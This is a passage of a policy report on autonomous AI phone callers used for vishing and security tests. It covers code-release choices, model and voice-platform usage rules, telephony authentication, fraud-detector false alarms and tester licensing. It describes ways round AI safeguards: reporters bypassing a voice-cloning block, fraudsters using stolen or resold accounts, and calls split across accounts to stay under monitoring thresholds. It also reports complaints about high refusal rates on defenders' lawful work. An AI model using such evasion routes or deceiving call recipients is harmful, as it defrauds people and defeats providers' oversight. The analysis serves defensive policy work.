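Figueiredo and colleagues did not release the code for ViKing either. They share it case by case, "solely for research purposes", and kept this policy between the paper's first version and its publication in 2025. Their public repository contains the study's instructions and videos, five transcripts and three demonstration recordings. However, the paper names every service and model version they used and prints the template for the language model's instructions. These details help other researchers check the work, but they would also save a criminal some of the trial and error that the researchers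 went through in three pilot studies.

GhostLine's developer published the whole tool, including ready-made plans for persuading the person on the phone, along with a notice limiting its use to authorised tests.

| Project | Code | What anyone can read | Who can get the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | private | design, costs, part of one call | nobody outside the team |
| ViKing | private | detailed design, instruction template, transcripts, recordings | researchers, case by case |
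| GhostLine | public | everything | anyone |

None of the three arrangements suits professional testers very well. A tester with a client's signed permission doesn't qualify for ViKing, because a company test is not research. GhostLine is available to testers and fraudsters on the same terms.

### The dispute over public attack tools

Security experts were already arguing about when to publish flaws when CERT/CC introduced its 45-day limit in 2000. Government Technology, a US magazine, quoted Russ Cooper, who ran a Windows security mailing list, as saying many people believed CERT/CC told only the makers about flaws it knew of. Cooper preferred to wait for the maker's response before going further. SecurityFocus, a rival source of security news, favoured full and immediate disclosure, and often posted working attack code while someone was still trying to reach the maker.

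Supporters of public tools argue that defenders need to see what they are defending against. A small company that can't afford a specialist firm can run a free tool, and researchers can study how the tool behaves and train software to recognise it. Testers can also learn from each other's work instead of building the same thing privately. Opponents reply that criminals get the same tool without having to develop it, and that the least skilled criminals benefit most.

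The best argument for publishing attack code is that once everyone can exploit a flaw, the software's maker has to fix it, and the code then stops working on updated machines. This argument is much weaker for an autonomous caller like GhostLine, which exploits an employee's willingness to help a colleague. No company can fix that with an update. A help desk can learn to call people back on a known number, but it doesn't need to see the tool to do that.

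Public code helps with detection, though perhaps less than its supporters expect. Training a detector requires many recordings of synthetic callers, which researchers can publish without the program that made them. ViKing's three recordings are far too few for training, but the same approach could supply thousands.

Attack tools can also be combined. SpecterOps, a security firm, documents Ghost Scout, a tool for testers who imitate attackers. It finds a company's employees, builds profiles of them with AI and writes personalised phishing messages. Someone could also use the profiles to prepare phone calls, so judging each tool separately may understate what a criminal can do with several.

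### How often criminals reuse public tools

Both sides need to know how often criminals use public tools, but nobody appears to have published a count for autonomous callers. Making one would be difficult because an autonomous caller runs on the attacker's machine or a provider's servers, leaving the victim with at most a recording of a voice. With malicious software, by contrast, investigators can recover a copy from the victim's computer and compare it with known public code.

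Similar designs don't prove copying either. ViKing, GhostLine and CallFlow have nearly the same layout, but most automated callers built independently from the same kinds of parts would too. To show copying, investigators would need the seized source code or a mistake that appears in both programs.

A count of criminal use would also have to specify whether it is a share of all gangs or of the tool's users. Suppose 50 of 1,000 vishing gangs use a public tool, and so do ten honest testers. The tool can seem unimportant because only 5% of the gangs use it, or indefensible because 83% of its users are criminals. Neither percentage shows how many of the 50 gangs would have written or bought something else if the tool had not existed, which is what a developer deciding whether to publish most needs to know.

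### Choices between secrecy and full release

**Publishing results without code** preserves most of the public benefit. Employers can learn from ViKing that a warning with specific examples worked better than a general one, and they can act on that without the program. But nobody outside the team can easily repeat the experiment or find errors in the software. CERT/CC's *Request Guidelines* recommend that people who publish on their own after failing to reach a company release only what users need to understand and limit the problem. A paper on a vishing caller can follow the same rule by describing the pretexts in general terms and leaving out the exact instructions.

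Giving vetted users access lets outside researchers check the work, but the developer has to decide who is trustworthy. Figueiredo and colleagues decide case by case but give no criteria, so an unknown researcher can't tell what would qualify. A single leak would also make the tool permanently public. Vetting works better if the developer runs the software and gives users limited access to it, because the developer can then see misuse and withdraw permission.

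Delaying release only helps if somebody uses the time to prepare a defence. Three months would be long enough for a voice-agent platform to fix a broken check, but it won't make employees less trusting. A developer who wants to delay should therefore be able to name the defence that will be ready by the end of the delay.

**Early notice without details.** In 2025, Project Zero began testing a policy of naming the maker, the product and the deadline about a week after reporting a flaw, while keeping the details private (Willis, 2025). With ordinary software, the product's name alone tells an attacker little, but announcing that a voice-agent platform has weak fraud controls tells criminals where to open an account. The Retell note has the same problem, so it would be safer to name a lenient platform only after it has had time to respond.

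**Advance notice to every provider.** Kriplani writes that Retell used OpenAI's models, but the list of notified companies doesn't include OpenAI or any telephony provider. CERT/CC may have contacted them informally, since it can share information with anyone able to help. For a caller like ViKing, the researchers would need to notify Twilio, Google, OpenAI and ElevenLabs, each of which could look for a different sign of abuse. Notifying more companies makes a leak more likely, and each may decide that another is responsible for the problem. A single report that sets a common deadline and states what each company could do would make it harder for them to leave the problem to one another.

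A developer can also publish only the parts of the tool that make a test safer, such as a tamper-proof log, a stop control and a check that the software dials only permitted numbers, and keep the persuasion plans private. The safety parts would be useful to every tester and of little value to a fraudster. Publishing them would give the profession more than GhostLine's notice does.

### What withholding achieves when anyone can buy the parts

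A fraudster who can't get ViKing's code can still buy everything it ran on. According to Mirage Security researchers cited by Help Net Security, the vishing service P1 uses voices from ElevenLabs, which also supplied ViKing and GhostLine. Withholding the code denies the fraudster only the roughly 1,000 lines that connect the parts, and perhaps the instructions. The language models that have sped up the search for software flaws can also write a program of that length.

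A rough calculation shows whom this hinders. If a caller costs *B* to build and *f* in fees per call, then *n* calls cost on average

*f* + *B* ÷ *n*

per call. ViKing's fees were $0.385 for a malicious call. Suppose that building a copy takes a programmer 80 hours at $50 an hour, or $4,000, which happens to equal the entry price of the criminal platform ATHR.

| Calls made | Average cost with free code | Average cost if the fraudster has to build it |
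|---|---|---|
| 100 | $0.39 | $40.39 |
| 10,000 | $0.39 | $0.79 |
| 100,000 | $0.39 | $0.43 |

Withholding the code is a real obstacle for someone who wants to try a hundred calls, but it makes almost no difference to a gang that plans 100,000. The 80 hours are a guess, and with AI help the true figure could be much lower, which would shrink the obstacle for beginners too. There is still a reason not to publish a complete tool, because beginners can do a lot of harm in total. But researchers shouldn't expect keeping their code secret to protect the public from organised fraud.

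GhostLine has no offline mode, as Starlog points out, so it stops working if any of its four providers closes the operator's account. Developers should be much more reluctant to release a complete caller that runs its AI on the user's own computer, because only the telephony provider could cut it off.

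## Safeguards at AI and phone companies

A tool like GhostLine needs accounts with several companies, and each can refuse the customer, block a call or close the account. Their published rules are strict about deception but mostly don't address deception that a client has ordered.

### What model developers allow

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, ban using its services for "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation". They also ban using someone's voice without consent in ways that could confuse people about whether it is genuine. Neither ban has an exception for security tests, but OpenAI can exempt a specific partner for a particular use after considering the partner, the safeguards and the partner's commitment to follow the terms. A testing firm could apply for an exemption, but OpenAI's only example concerns national security and law enforcement, so it is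 hard to predict whether the firm would get one.

OpenAI has extra rules for ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a user's behalf. *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* prohibits impersonating people or organisations "without consent or legal right", which suggests that a client's consent could matter. But OpenAI's general policies also apply, so a tester can't rely on this wording alone.

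Anthropic's *Usage Policy* makes an exception for authorised testing only in its section on attacking computer systems. That section bans gaining unauthorised access through "technical attacks or social engineering" but permits security testing that the system's owner has authorised. The section on fraud bans phishing and social engineering with no such exception. The policy also bans fake personas that convince people they are talking to a human. A tester who phones a help desk to get a login therefore seems to have permission under one section but not the others.

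The fraud section probably doesn't ban all test calls. The same sentence bans malware, yet Anthropic lets approved security teams develop attack tools. If a client's authorisation makes that work acceptable, it could make a test call acceptable too. But unlike developing a tool, a test call deceives an employee who hasn't authorised it. A tester should get Anthropic's answer in writing before relying on this argument.

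Both companies monitor how customers use their models and can suspend accounts. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes bans on accounts tied to fraud networks, probably in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, which had used ChatGPT for scam scripts, translation and impersonation. The bans don't show what share of fraudsters OpenAI catches.

The ViKing experiment incidentally tested the safeguards of its four providers. Of its 240 malicious calls, 236 ended with the participant either revealing the secret or keeping it, and technical faults ended the other four. The safeguards therefore stopped at most four calls, and probably none. The experiment used models from 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often.

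### Access programmes for security testers

OpenAI and Anthropic both relax some of their models' safeguards for security professionals who pass a check. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of requests for advanced hacking help, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only approved customers can use, completed 95%. The requests concerned breaking into computers, so the figures don't show how either model would handle a request for a vishing pretext.

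Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, each have a tier for penetration testers:

| | Anthropic, Red Team Access | OpenAI, Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | organisations | organisations |
| What it covers | authorised penetration testing, attack tools | authorised penetration testing, attack tools |
| Work for clients | needs separate approval | needs a separate partner programme |
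| Social engineering | not mentioned | not mentioned |

Anthropic's programme changes only its cyber safeguards. Anthropic says the cyber filters on its model Claude Fable 5 do not cover fraud and social engineering "without malware or other cyber context", but that separate filters block some of these topics. An approved tester could therefore still be blocked by a fraud filter that the programme does not relax. A call to obtain a login for a wider penetration test is more likely to count as having a cyber context than a call to learn what the staff badges look like.

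The conditions for client work are another obstacle. Anthropic's terms for a security service require the tester's staff to review the results before the customer receives them, and bar the customer from prompting the model or seeing its raw output. But an autonomous caller speaks the model's sentences directly to the client's employee, whose answers steer the model. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that give customers this much contact with the model. OpenAI similarly expects its service partners' staff to remain "hands-on-keyboard".

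A human tester could plausibly use either programme to prepare a call, but an autonomous caller doesn't seem to fit either one without special permission. Companies such as GhostEye already sell automated test calls, so they must use other models, have private agreements or interpret the rules more generously.

Some of the evidence Anthropic requests would also be useful for phone tests. It asks in-house testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A small outside firm has to show a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and a recent contract, report or client reference. Anthropic's published list does not require outside firms to confirm advance approval, although they are the most likely to misjudge who can approve a test, as Coalfire did in Iowa.

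OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that giving a tester access to a model does not set the scope of the tester's work. OpenAI advises developers to compare each sensitive action with the approved scope before the software carries it out, and to block the action if nobody is available to review it. For an autonomous caller, that would mean checking every number against the permitted list just before dialling.

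### Voice companies and voice-agent platforms

ElevenLabs, which supplies voices to ViKing, GhostLine and CallFlow, updated its prohibited-use policy in October 2026. The policy also covers customers who buy through a reseller or run the software on their own machines. ElevenLabs can require prior approval for risky uses. It considers the purpose of the content when it reviews a possible violation, so a tester's contract with a client would be relevant. Anyone who thinks a customer has used their voice without consent can report it.

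ElevenLabs also sells complete voice agents. Its *Safety framework for AI voice agents* recommends that an agent tell people at the start of a conversation that they are speaking with an AI. An agent posing as an automated IT assistant could follow this advice, though one posing as a human technician could not. The company also cites a certification called AIUC-1, under which it says independent evaluators subject AI agents to simulated attacks every quarter. The certification may reassure a bank that wants an agent to answer its phones, but it is little evidence that other customers are honest.

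For a 2025 study, Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, tried to clone a voice from publicly available audio with products from six companies. ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify had no technical check that the speaker had agreed and only asked customers to confirm that they had the right to clone the voice. Descript and Resemble AI had extra steps meant to make cloning without consent harder. Four of the six companies let customers open an account with little more than a name or an e-mail address.

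The study is nearly two years old and examined voice cloning, not phone fraud. Requiring proof of the speaker's consent would protect a colleague whose voice a tester or criminal wants to imitate, but it would not stop a caller from posing as an unfamiliar technician, because that caller can use any stock voice.

Blocking particular voices protects even fewer people. ElevenLabs introduced a list of forbidden voices after someone used its tools in a robocall impersonating President Biden. 404 Media's *ElevenLabs Block on Cloning Biden's Voice Easily Bypassed* describes how reporters bypassed the block on his voice in their own tests.

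Voice-agent platforms are in a better position to notice fraud because they can see the whole call, but there is little public evidence of how well they use this information. For example, Retell AI's business profiles do not show that it checks every customer before the first call. CERT/CC's note on Retell recommends human approval of high-volume tasks, which would be a sensible minimum.

Nobody appears to have published an independent comparison of how platforms such as Retell, Vapi and Bland screen new customers. Researchers could make one with volunteers as call recipients, but OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing", so researchers who test a platform that runs on its models may need permission from the company whose safeguards they want to examine.

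Companies now need OpenAI's approval to give others direct access to its models, but not to use a model for their own applications' features. A voice-agent platform whose customers write their own instructions could arguably fall into either group. If OpenAI required approval for these platforms, it could make customer verification a condition.

### The company that places the call

The telephony provider usually knows least about the conversation, but it can stop the call from reaching anyone. Twilio prohibits misleading caller-ID information and calls that attract too many complaints. It also prohibits high volumes of unanswered calls from one number and short average call lengths, and warns that other carriers may block customers who make such calls.

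These limits work better against robocalls than against an autonomous caller that holds a conversation. In Fang and colleagues' experiment, the successful scams took between 77 and 183 seconds, so they would raise a customer's average call length. Complaints arrive late, if at all, because an employee who believed the pretext doesn't yet know there is anything to complain about. An honest test could break the limit on unanswered calls if most of the staff are in a meeting.

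US providers also have a legal duty to know their customers. The FCC rule on artificial voices, § 64.1200, requires them to take effective steps to stop new and renewing customers from making illegal calls. Providers largely choose how to do this, and could ask for anything from an e-mail address to company records and a description of the planned calls.

Helton's *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* compares Anthropic's verification of security users with the identity checks banks carry out before opening an account. The comparison is useful, but Anthropic verifies only customers who want looser cyber safeguards, while banks have to identify every customer. A fraudster who can describe a scam as ordinary customer service has no reason to apply for special access. Verifying customers would therefore do more good when they first want to phone strangers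 in bulk.

Even a careful check shows only who opened the account and what they said they would do with it. It makes fraud riskier for people who use their own names, and it gives investigators a starting point.

### What an authenticated number proves

Fraudsters can make a false number appear on the recipient's phone. STIR/SHAKEN, a pair of technical standards that the FCC has made mandatory for US calls over internet-based networks, makes this harder. The provider where the call starts adds a digital signature to it, and the receiving carrier checks that signature. The signature includes one of three attestation levels, which tell the receiving carrier how much the originating provider is vouching for:

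| Level | What the originating provider vouches for |
|---|---|
| A | it knows the customer, who has the right to use the number |
| B | it knows the customer, but not whether they may use the number |
| C | neither, because it only passed on a call from elsewhere |

*CALLSHIELD* (Rabhi, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) reports that 25% of calls with level B and 33% of those with level C are robocalls. Some robocalls are lawful, such as pharmacy reminders, so these percentages are not fraud rates. They still show why a signature alone is a poor reason to trust a call. Older equipment also often strips signatures from calls, and the American system does not extend worldwide.

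A fraudster doesn't need to fake a number. Someone who registers a company, rents a number and phones employees from it can properly receive level A attestation, because the provider knows the customer and the customer is allowed to use the number. Attestation does not verify what the caller tells the employee. ShinyHunters phoned people through a breached company's own calling feature, so those calls could also have carried a genuine signature from the company's provider.

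Providers can also get the level wrong. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls that used a cloned voice of President Biden and displayed the number of a local political figure who was not involved. The provider Lingo Telecom signed the calls at level A, relying on its customer's assurances. The receiving carriers could not tell from the signature that nobody had checked the right to use the number. Lingo later paid a $1 million penalty to the FCC.

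To trace a call after the event, an industry group asks the receiving carrier which company handed it the call, then asks that company the same question, until it reaches the provider where the call began. The FCC requires US providers to answer within 24 hours, so tracing a call that passed through five companies could take five days. A valid signature shortens the search because it identifies the company that signed the call. The trace ends at a customer account, so its usefulness depends on how well the provider checked who opened the account.

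The receiving carrier can block a suspicious call or display a warning, but it generally doesn't hear the pretext or know that the client has given permission. To avoid being blocked, a tester could tell the client's phone department in advance, but that won't help if the calls tie up the lines, as they did at Arizona State.

### Authenticating the caller by sound

Some researchers want to authenticate callers through the call's audio, so that the method works on any network. In CallShield, by Rabhi and colleagues, two people or organisations agree on a secret key in advance. During a call, software hides data in the speech at 25 bits a second. The recipient's phone uses this channel to send a challenge, and the caller's phone can produce the right response only if it has the key.

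Rabhi and colleagues report that, in tests under simulated phone conditions, authentication succeeded in 99.2% of attempts with clean audio and over 95% with common distortions. No attacker without the key got through. But authentication took 63 seconds on average, nearly as long as the shortest successful scam in Fang and colleagues' experiment, and the recipient would have to wait for it to finish before discussing anything sensitive.

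Each pair of people needs its own key, which also limits where this is practical. An IT department that phones 200 employees needs 200 keys. If all 200 employees wanted to authenticate one another, they would need 19,900 keys (200 × 199 ÷ 2). Honest people calling for the first time, such as suppliers, have no key.

*ULTRASOUND WATERMARK* (Hao, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks whether a live person is speaking. The caller's smartphone emits ultrasound, picks up its reflections from the moving mouth and jaw, and adds a hidden mark to the speech that matches those movements. Synthetic speech has no mouth movements for the mark to match. In tests with 22 speakers and eight phones, the delay stayed below 200 milliseconds.

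Both people on a call need the app, which seriously limits its use at a help desk that takes calls from anyone. Hao and colleagues list live human impersonators among the threats their system resists, but all four of their attack scenarios use replayed or artificial speech, so a fraudster who talks naturally into a phone with the app might pass.

Voice companies could instead hide a mark in all the audio they generate, so that an investigator with a recording could identify the company whose software produced it. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that evaluations of speech synthesis rarely cover this kind of traceability. A mark would also have to survive the phone line. Hao and colleagues note that phone compression and echo often remove the traces that detectors of fake voices look for. Even a mark that survived would prove only that the voice was artificial, not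 that the call was fraudulent, since legitimate services such as a dentist's booking agent also use artificial voices.

These systems would be most useful for calls within a company. If the IT department always authenticated itself, employees could refuse to discuss logins with anyone who didn't. But a company can get much of the same protection today by having staff hang up and call back on a known number.

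### Why most fraud alerts would be wrong

Companies that can read call transcripts could use software to check every call for fraud, but even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when fraud is rare. If a platform carries one million calls and 0.1% are fraudulent, a detector that catches 95% of the fraudulent calls and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones would flag 950 fraudulent calls and 9,990 honest ones.

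| | Calls | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 1,000 | 950 |
| Honest | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,940 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 alerts are correct, or 8.7%. In general, the share of correct alerts is

*pd* ÷ [*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

where *p* is the share of calls that are fraudulent, *d* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of honest calls it flags. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each alert, this example takes about 912 hours of work. Closing an account after a single alert would punish far more honest customers than criminals.

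About 49% of the alerts would be correct if the false alarm rate fell from 1% to 0.1%, or if the original detector were applied only to a group of customers in which 1% of calls are fraudulent. New accounts might be such a group, which is one reason to combine monitoring with customer verification.

Counting alerts by account works even better. Over 1,000 calls, a fraudster's account would produce about 950 alerts, while an honest account would produce about ten. OpenAI uses thresholds in its monitoring for suspicious hacking, and it can suspend one user instead of a whole organisation if the organisation labels its users separately. A voice-agent platform could do the same for each of its customers.

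False alarms cluster with this method. A debt collector who asks everyone for their date of birth could trigger the detector on most calls. Criminals can also split their calls among several accounts so that each one stays below the threshold. A detector for false identities would correctly flag nearly every call in a permitted test. The transcript doesn't show that the client signed a contract, so the platform needs that information from another source.

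### Proof of control over each number

A platform could refuse to make a deceptive test call until the client proves that it controls the number. Twilio has long had a similar rule for free trial accounts, which can call only numbers that the customer has verified. Anthropic similarly requires companies that use Claude through a cloud provider to run a command or complete a setup step in their cloud account to prove that they administer it.

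The usual way to verify that someone controls a phone number is to call it and have the person who answers read back a code. In a test of 200 employees, those calls would alert all of them to the test. Instead, the client's carrier could confirm that the client subscribes to a block of numbers, or the client's phone administrator could change a setting that only an administrator can reach. Neither method would involve the employees. The platform should repeat the check shortly before the test.

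This rule would prevent one of the worst mistakes an honest tester can make, which is calling the wrong people. If 2% of the numbers on a list of 200 are wrong, an autonomous caller will deceive about four strangers. The platform would reject those numbers, and a malfunctioning caller could not dial outside the list. The rule would also exclude employees' private mobiles, which the employer does not control. That is mostly an advantage, because calls to them carry the greatest legal risk, but a client could not test staff who use only their own phones.

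Someone who controls a phone number does not necessarily have authority over the person who answers, who may work for a supplier. The platform would also have to end any call that a recipient transferred to an unverified number, or the rule would protect only the first person to answer.

The hardest part is deciding which calls the rule covers. Ordinary businesses phone customers whose numbers they don't control, so a platform can't demand proof of control for every call. A fraudster will avoid the rule by claiming to run an ordinary business. The rule would still help the platform deal with alerts, because a call made under a false identity is probably a permitted test if it goes to a verified number, and breaks the rule if it goes to any other number, whoever makes it. Like other controls on outgoing calls, the rule can't help with callback phishing, in which the victim places the call.

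### Callers that no AI company can stop

Model developers can enforce their rules only on people who use their services. Anyone can download an open model, and the developer can't withdraw copies already downloaded. If an operator runs the model and the rest of the calling agent on their own computer, only the telephony provider can intervene, so its checks matter more as open models improve.

Criminals can also obtain access that someone else has paid for or qualified for. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, as attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). The Centre considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, though not new in kind.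 Its report concerned hacking in general rather than autonomous callers, but a vishing gang could use the same sources.

Anthropic bans unauthorised resale, and OpenAI bans reselling or sharing Daybreak access. Both companies can therefore close a reseller's account, but they first have to notice that many strangers are using it.

Stolen accounts are a particular problem for access programmes because the thief inherits the owner's good reputation. IT Brief New Zealand describes criminals getting such accounts through phishing and resale markets. OpenAI has therefore required individual Daybreak users to have a physical security key since October 2026. For its most capable cyber model, it also accepts requests only from approved internet addresses. Voice-agent platforms could use the same protections for accounts that make hundreds of calls. A stolen account at a bank's voice provider would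 be especially valuable to a fraudster because its calls might come from the bank's real number.

### Privacy and blocked tests

To monitor for fraud, a company reads conversations that include people who are not its customers. In a phone test, that person is an employee, who may reveal a password or mention an illness. Anthropic requires most participants in its verification programme to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. This is reasonable for a model that writes attack software, but it conflicts with the advice to keep as little as possible from a test call. The provider could reduce the conflict by deleting transcripts after a few days if they raised no alert.

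Verification intrudes on testers' privacy too, since they may have to hand over a passport and a live photograph. It can also fail. OpenAI says a technical fault in its verification process led it to remove access from some individual Daybreak accounts, whose owners then had to apply again. Testers should plan for losing access halfway through a test, so that no employee is left waiting for a debriefing.

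Overcautious filters also block lawful work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have run into high refusal rates across the leading models. Anthropic acknowledges that it deliberately blocks some harmless requests as a "safety margin", and that it widened this margin for Claude Fable 5 compared with earlier models.

A filter that blocks some legitimate uses is easier to justify for autonomous callers than for most security work. If it blocks a test call, the client can have a human tester phone the help desk instead, which takes some time and money, whereas strangers may lose their savings if a fraudulent caller gets through. The case for blocking weakens once a provider has verified the tester, the client, the numbers and the dates, because the provider then has much more information about the test than a filter could get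 from the transcript.

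## Licensing testers and tools

A provider that wants to know whether a tester is genuine has to collect the evidence itself. A government licence could supply some of that evidence, and Singapore, Malaysia and Ghana already require firms that sell penetration tests to hold one. These licences were designed for testing computers, so they apply unevenly to phone calls, and none of them mentions autonomous callers.

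### Four things a state could license

| What needs the licence | What the state would check | Who could lose it | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The individual tester | identity, criminal record, training | the person who runs the caller | a firm that pushes its staff to skip safeguards |
| The firm | owners, managers, finances, records | the firm, and with it all its testers | a careless employee, until something goes wrong |
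| The tool | built-in limits and how the seller chooses buyers | the developer or seller | copies and home-made callers |
| The single test | the client's permission, pretext, numbers, dates and supervision | the tester and client, for that test | calls that nobody registers |

Licensing individuals works best when the licensed person speaks on the call. With an autonomous caller, one person may write the pretext, another may start the calls and a third may supervise them. The state would have to decide which of them needs a licence, but it could avoid that decision by licensing the firm, which is responsible for all three.

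A tool can change after inspection, because its user can load a new pretext and the provider can update the language model. The state would therefore have to approve each combination of software, model and pretext, which is close to approving each test.

A regulator can establish that a client has the right to consent to particular calls only by licensing each test separately. Coalfire would probably have passed any check on its honesty and skill, but the dispute in Iowa was about whether its client could authorise entry to one building. Approving every test would be slow and expensive. EU authorities do approve each threat-led test of important financial firms, but those tests take months anyway.

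A cheaper licensing scheme would have testers register the phone numbers and dates in advance, so that a phone company or the police could check whether a suspicious call was part of a test. They should receive only a yes or no answer, because a criminal with the full list would know when a company's staff were likely to be tested and could pass off a real attack as part of the exercise.

### Singapore's licence for testing firms

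Singapore's *Cybersecurity Act 2018* makes it an offence to sell or advertise penetration tests without a licence. The maximum penalty is a fine of S$50,000 and two years in prison. An unlicensed firm also can't sue a client who refuses to pay, which may worry a small firm more than the remote chance of prosecution. This part of the act took effect only in April 2022, after the government consulted the industry.

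The licensing officer can refuse anyone who is not "fit and proper". The officer considers matters such as convictions for fraud or dishonesty, civil judgments, bankruptcy, mental disorder and an earlier revocation. For a firm, the officer looks at the directors, partners and managers. The firm's employees need no licence of their own, according to the *FAQs* (2022) of CSRO, the office that runs the scheme. The state therefore doesn't check the criminal record of the employee who sets up an autonomous caller unless that person also helps run the firm.

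For every job, the firm must record the client's name and address, who provided the service, the date and the type of service, and keep the record for at least three years. An investigator could use the record to find out who ordered a test, but the required details do not include whom the software phoned, what it said or who approved the pretext.

If a firm breaks the rules, the officer can revoke its licence, suspend it for up to six months, or fine it up to S$10,000 per breach and S$50,000 in total. The officer has to give written notice before revoking or suspending, and can act within the next 14 days only after giving the firm a chance to respond. At Starlog's rate of 200 calls a night, a faulty caller could make 2,800 calls in 14 days, so a regulator's power to revoke a licence can't replace a stop control.

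Singapore tightened its licensing conditions this year. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Closing Note to the Consultation on the Licensing Framework* (2026) gives licensees until December 31, 2026 to obtain the third tier of the Cyber Trust mark, which certifies a company's own security. The agency accepts only one alternative, the international standard ISO/IEC 27001. According to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *CSA to Raise Cybersecurity Standards for Critical Information Infrastructure Owners (Factsheet)* (2026), the mark has covered AI security since last year. An assessor might therefore check how well a firm protects its autonomous caller from theft, but that is separate from how the caller treats the people it phones.

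Renewed licences will also last five years instead of two. In 2022 the agency defended the shorter term as a way to reassess whether licensees were still fit and proper. It now relies more on firms to report their own convictions and bankruptcies within 30 days.

One of the conditions bars licensees from making "any false representation in the course of advertising or providing the Service", which, read literally, covers every pretext used in a phone test. The agency is very unlikely to have meant to ban pretexts, since the act lists social engineering as part of penetration testing. The condition is probably meant to stop firms from misleading their clients, but a careful tester would ask the agency to confirm this.

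The same conditions set detailed limits on the use of the client's information, but they protect the call recipient only through more general duties, such as obeying data protection law and acting with "honesty and integrity".

### Which phone tests need the Singapore licence

The *Cybersecurity Act 2018* defines a penetration test as a service that assesses a computer system's security by searching for weaknesses and compromising its defences. It lists activities that count, including "utilising social engineering to assess the level of vulnerability of an organisation". The October 2025 amendments left this wording unchanged. The wording doesn't mention phones, but it doesn't limit social engineering to e-mail either.

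A firm that phones a client's help desk to get a login almost certainly needs a licence. A call that only asks what the staff badges look like is less clear, because a court could decide that the opening words about computers limit the whole list. The agency reasoned in a similar way about vulnerability scans, which it does not license because they stop short of compromising the client's defences. It gave that view in the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Industry Consultation on the Licensing Framework for Cybersecurity Service Providers* (2022), along with several exemptions:

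| Arrangement | Does anyone need a licence? |
|---|---|
| A local firm phones a client's help desk for a fee | yes |
| A foreign firm does the same for a client in Singapore | yes |
| A reseller sells another firm's phone tests | yes, both firms |
| A company's own security team phones its staff | no |
| A developer supplies a tool that users install without further help | no |
| A university phones volunteers without charging anyone | no |

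A Singapore company could therefore download GhostLine and phone its own employees without the developer, the company or its security team needing a licence. That is probably the riskiest arrangement in the table, since the people running the software may never have run a phone test. A product such as GhostEye is harder to classify. The client installs nothing and the vendor runs the calls, so it looks more like a service than a tool, and the vendor would probably need a licence.

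A client who hires an unlicensed tester commits no offence under the act. This protects a small company that didn't know the rules, but a client who wants a cheaper test also risks little by ignoring them.

### Malaysia and Ghana

Malaysia's *Cyber Security (Licensing of Cyber Security Service Provider) Regulations 2024* (Attorney General's Chambers, 2024) use almost the same definition, including social engineering. But the rules do not apply if the computer being tested is outside Malaysia. That exemption makes sense for a server test, but a phone test targets a person. If staff in Kuala Lumpur give away a login to a system hosted in Singapore, the tester could argue that it needs no Malaysian licence.

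Ghana goes further by approving people as well as firms. Professionals must submit a CV and a reference and agree to a background check. To get a licence, a firm must show that its professionals are accredited and that it has insurance or is willing to get it, according to the Cyber Security Authority's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) on the Licensing Of CSPs*. Insurance is a useful condition for licensing autonomous callers, because a small tester might otherwise be unable to compensate people its software harmed.

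| | Singapore | Malaysia | Ghana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs approval | firms and self-employed testers | firms and self-employed testers | firms and individual professionals |
| Social engineering named | yes | yes | no, but the authority can consider unlisted services |
| Maximum penalty without a licence | S$50,000 and two years in prison | RM500,000 and ten years in prison | the damage caused plus the money made |

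ASEAN Briefing's *Malaysia’s Cyber Security Act 2024* gives the Malaysian maximum. Ghana's penalty looks weak for a test that does no damage, because an unlicensed firm with a one-in-four chance of having to hand over its earnings would still keep three quarters of them on average.

By September 2024, Ghana had approved 145 firms, facilities and professionals, according to the Cyber Security Authority's *Second Batch of Cybersecurity Players Licenced* (2024). The second batch of 94 included 69 individuals but only 18 service providers. A foreign firm that doesn't register in Ghana has to partner with a licensed, Ghanaian-owned firm. The International Trade Administration's *Ghana Cybersecurity Services Licensing*, a US government summary, notes that the authority had not yet defined what counts as a partnership. A rule like this makes it easier to hold someone in the country responsible,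 but it protects local firms from competition.

### Accreditation and investigators' licences

Voluntary accreditation can work much like a licence if enough clients insist on it. CSRO's *Buyer's Guide for PT* advises clients in Singapore to check a tester's licence and to ask whether the firm has CREST accreditation. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, reports that Singapore's rules for critical infrastructure, which require owners to simulate an attack at least every 24 months, also refer to "CREST or equivalent" accreditation. The licence mainly screens out dishonest managers, while accreditation gives the client some evidence of skill.

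A firm that loses its accreditation can keep working for clients who don't ask about it. Accreditation also protects clients better than it protects the people called. A client who receives a poor report can complain or hire someone else, but an employee frightened by a call has no say in who runs the next test. CREST could address this by requiring phone testers to debrief the people they call and give them a way to complain.

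In the United States, some phone testers may need a private investigator's licence. California requires one for anyone in the business of investigating matters such as a person's conduct, knowledge or trustworthiness. Testers who tell an employer which employee gave away a password arguably fit that description, while those who report only failure rates by department fit it less well.

The American Bar Association urged states in 2008 not to require investigators' licences for testing computer networks. Investigative experience is little guide to whether someone can safely probe a server. It is more relevant to a vishing test, since investigators also have to know the limits on pretexts and recording. Still, California's requirement of 6,000 hours of investigative work would exclude many competent testers, and meeting it would not show that a tester could supervise software. Testers should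 check each state's rules, because definitions and exemptions vary.

### Cobalt Strike and control through the seller

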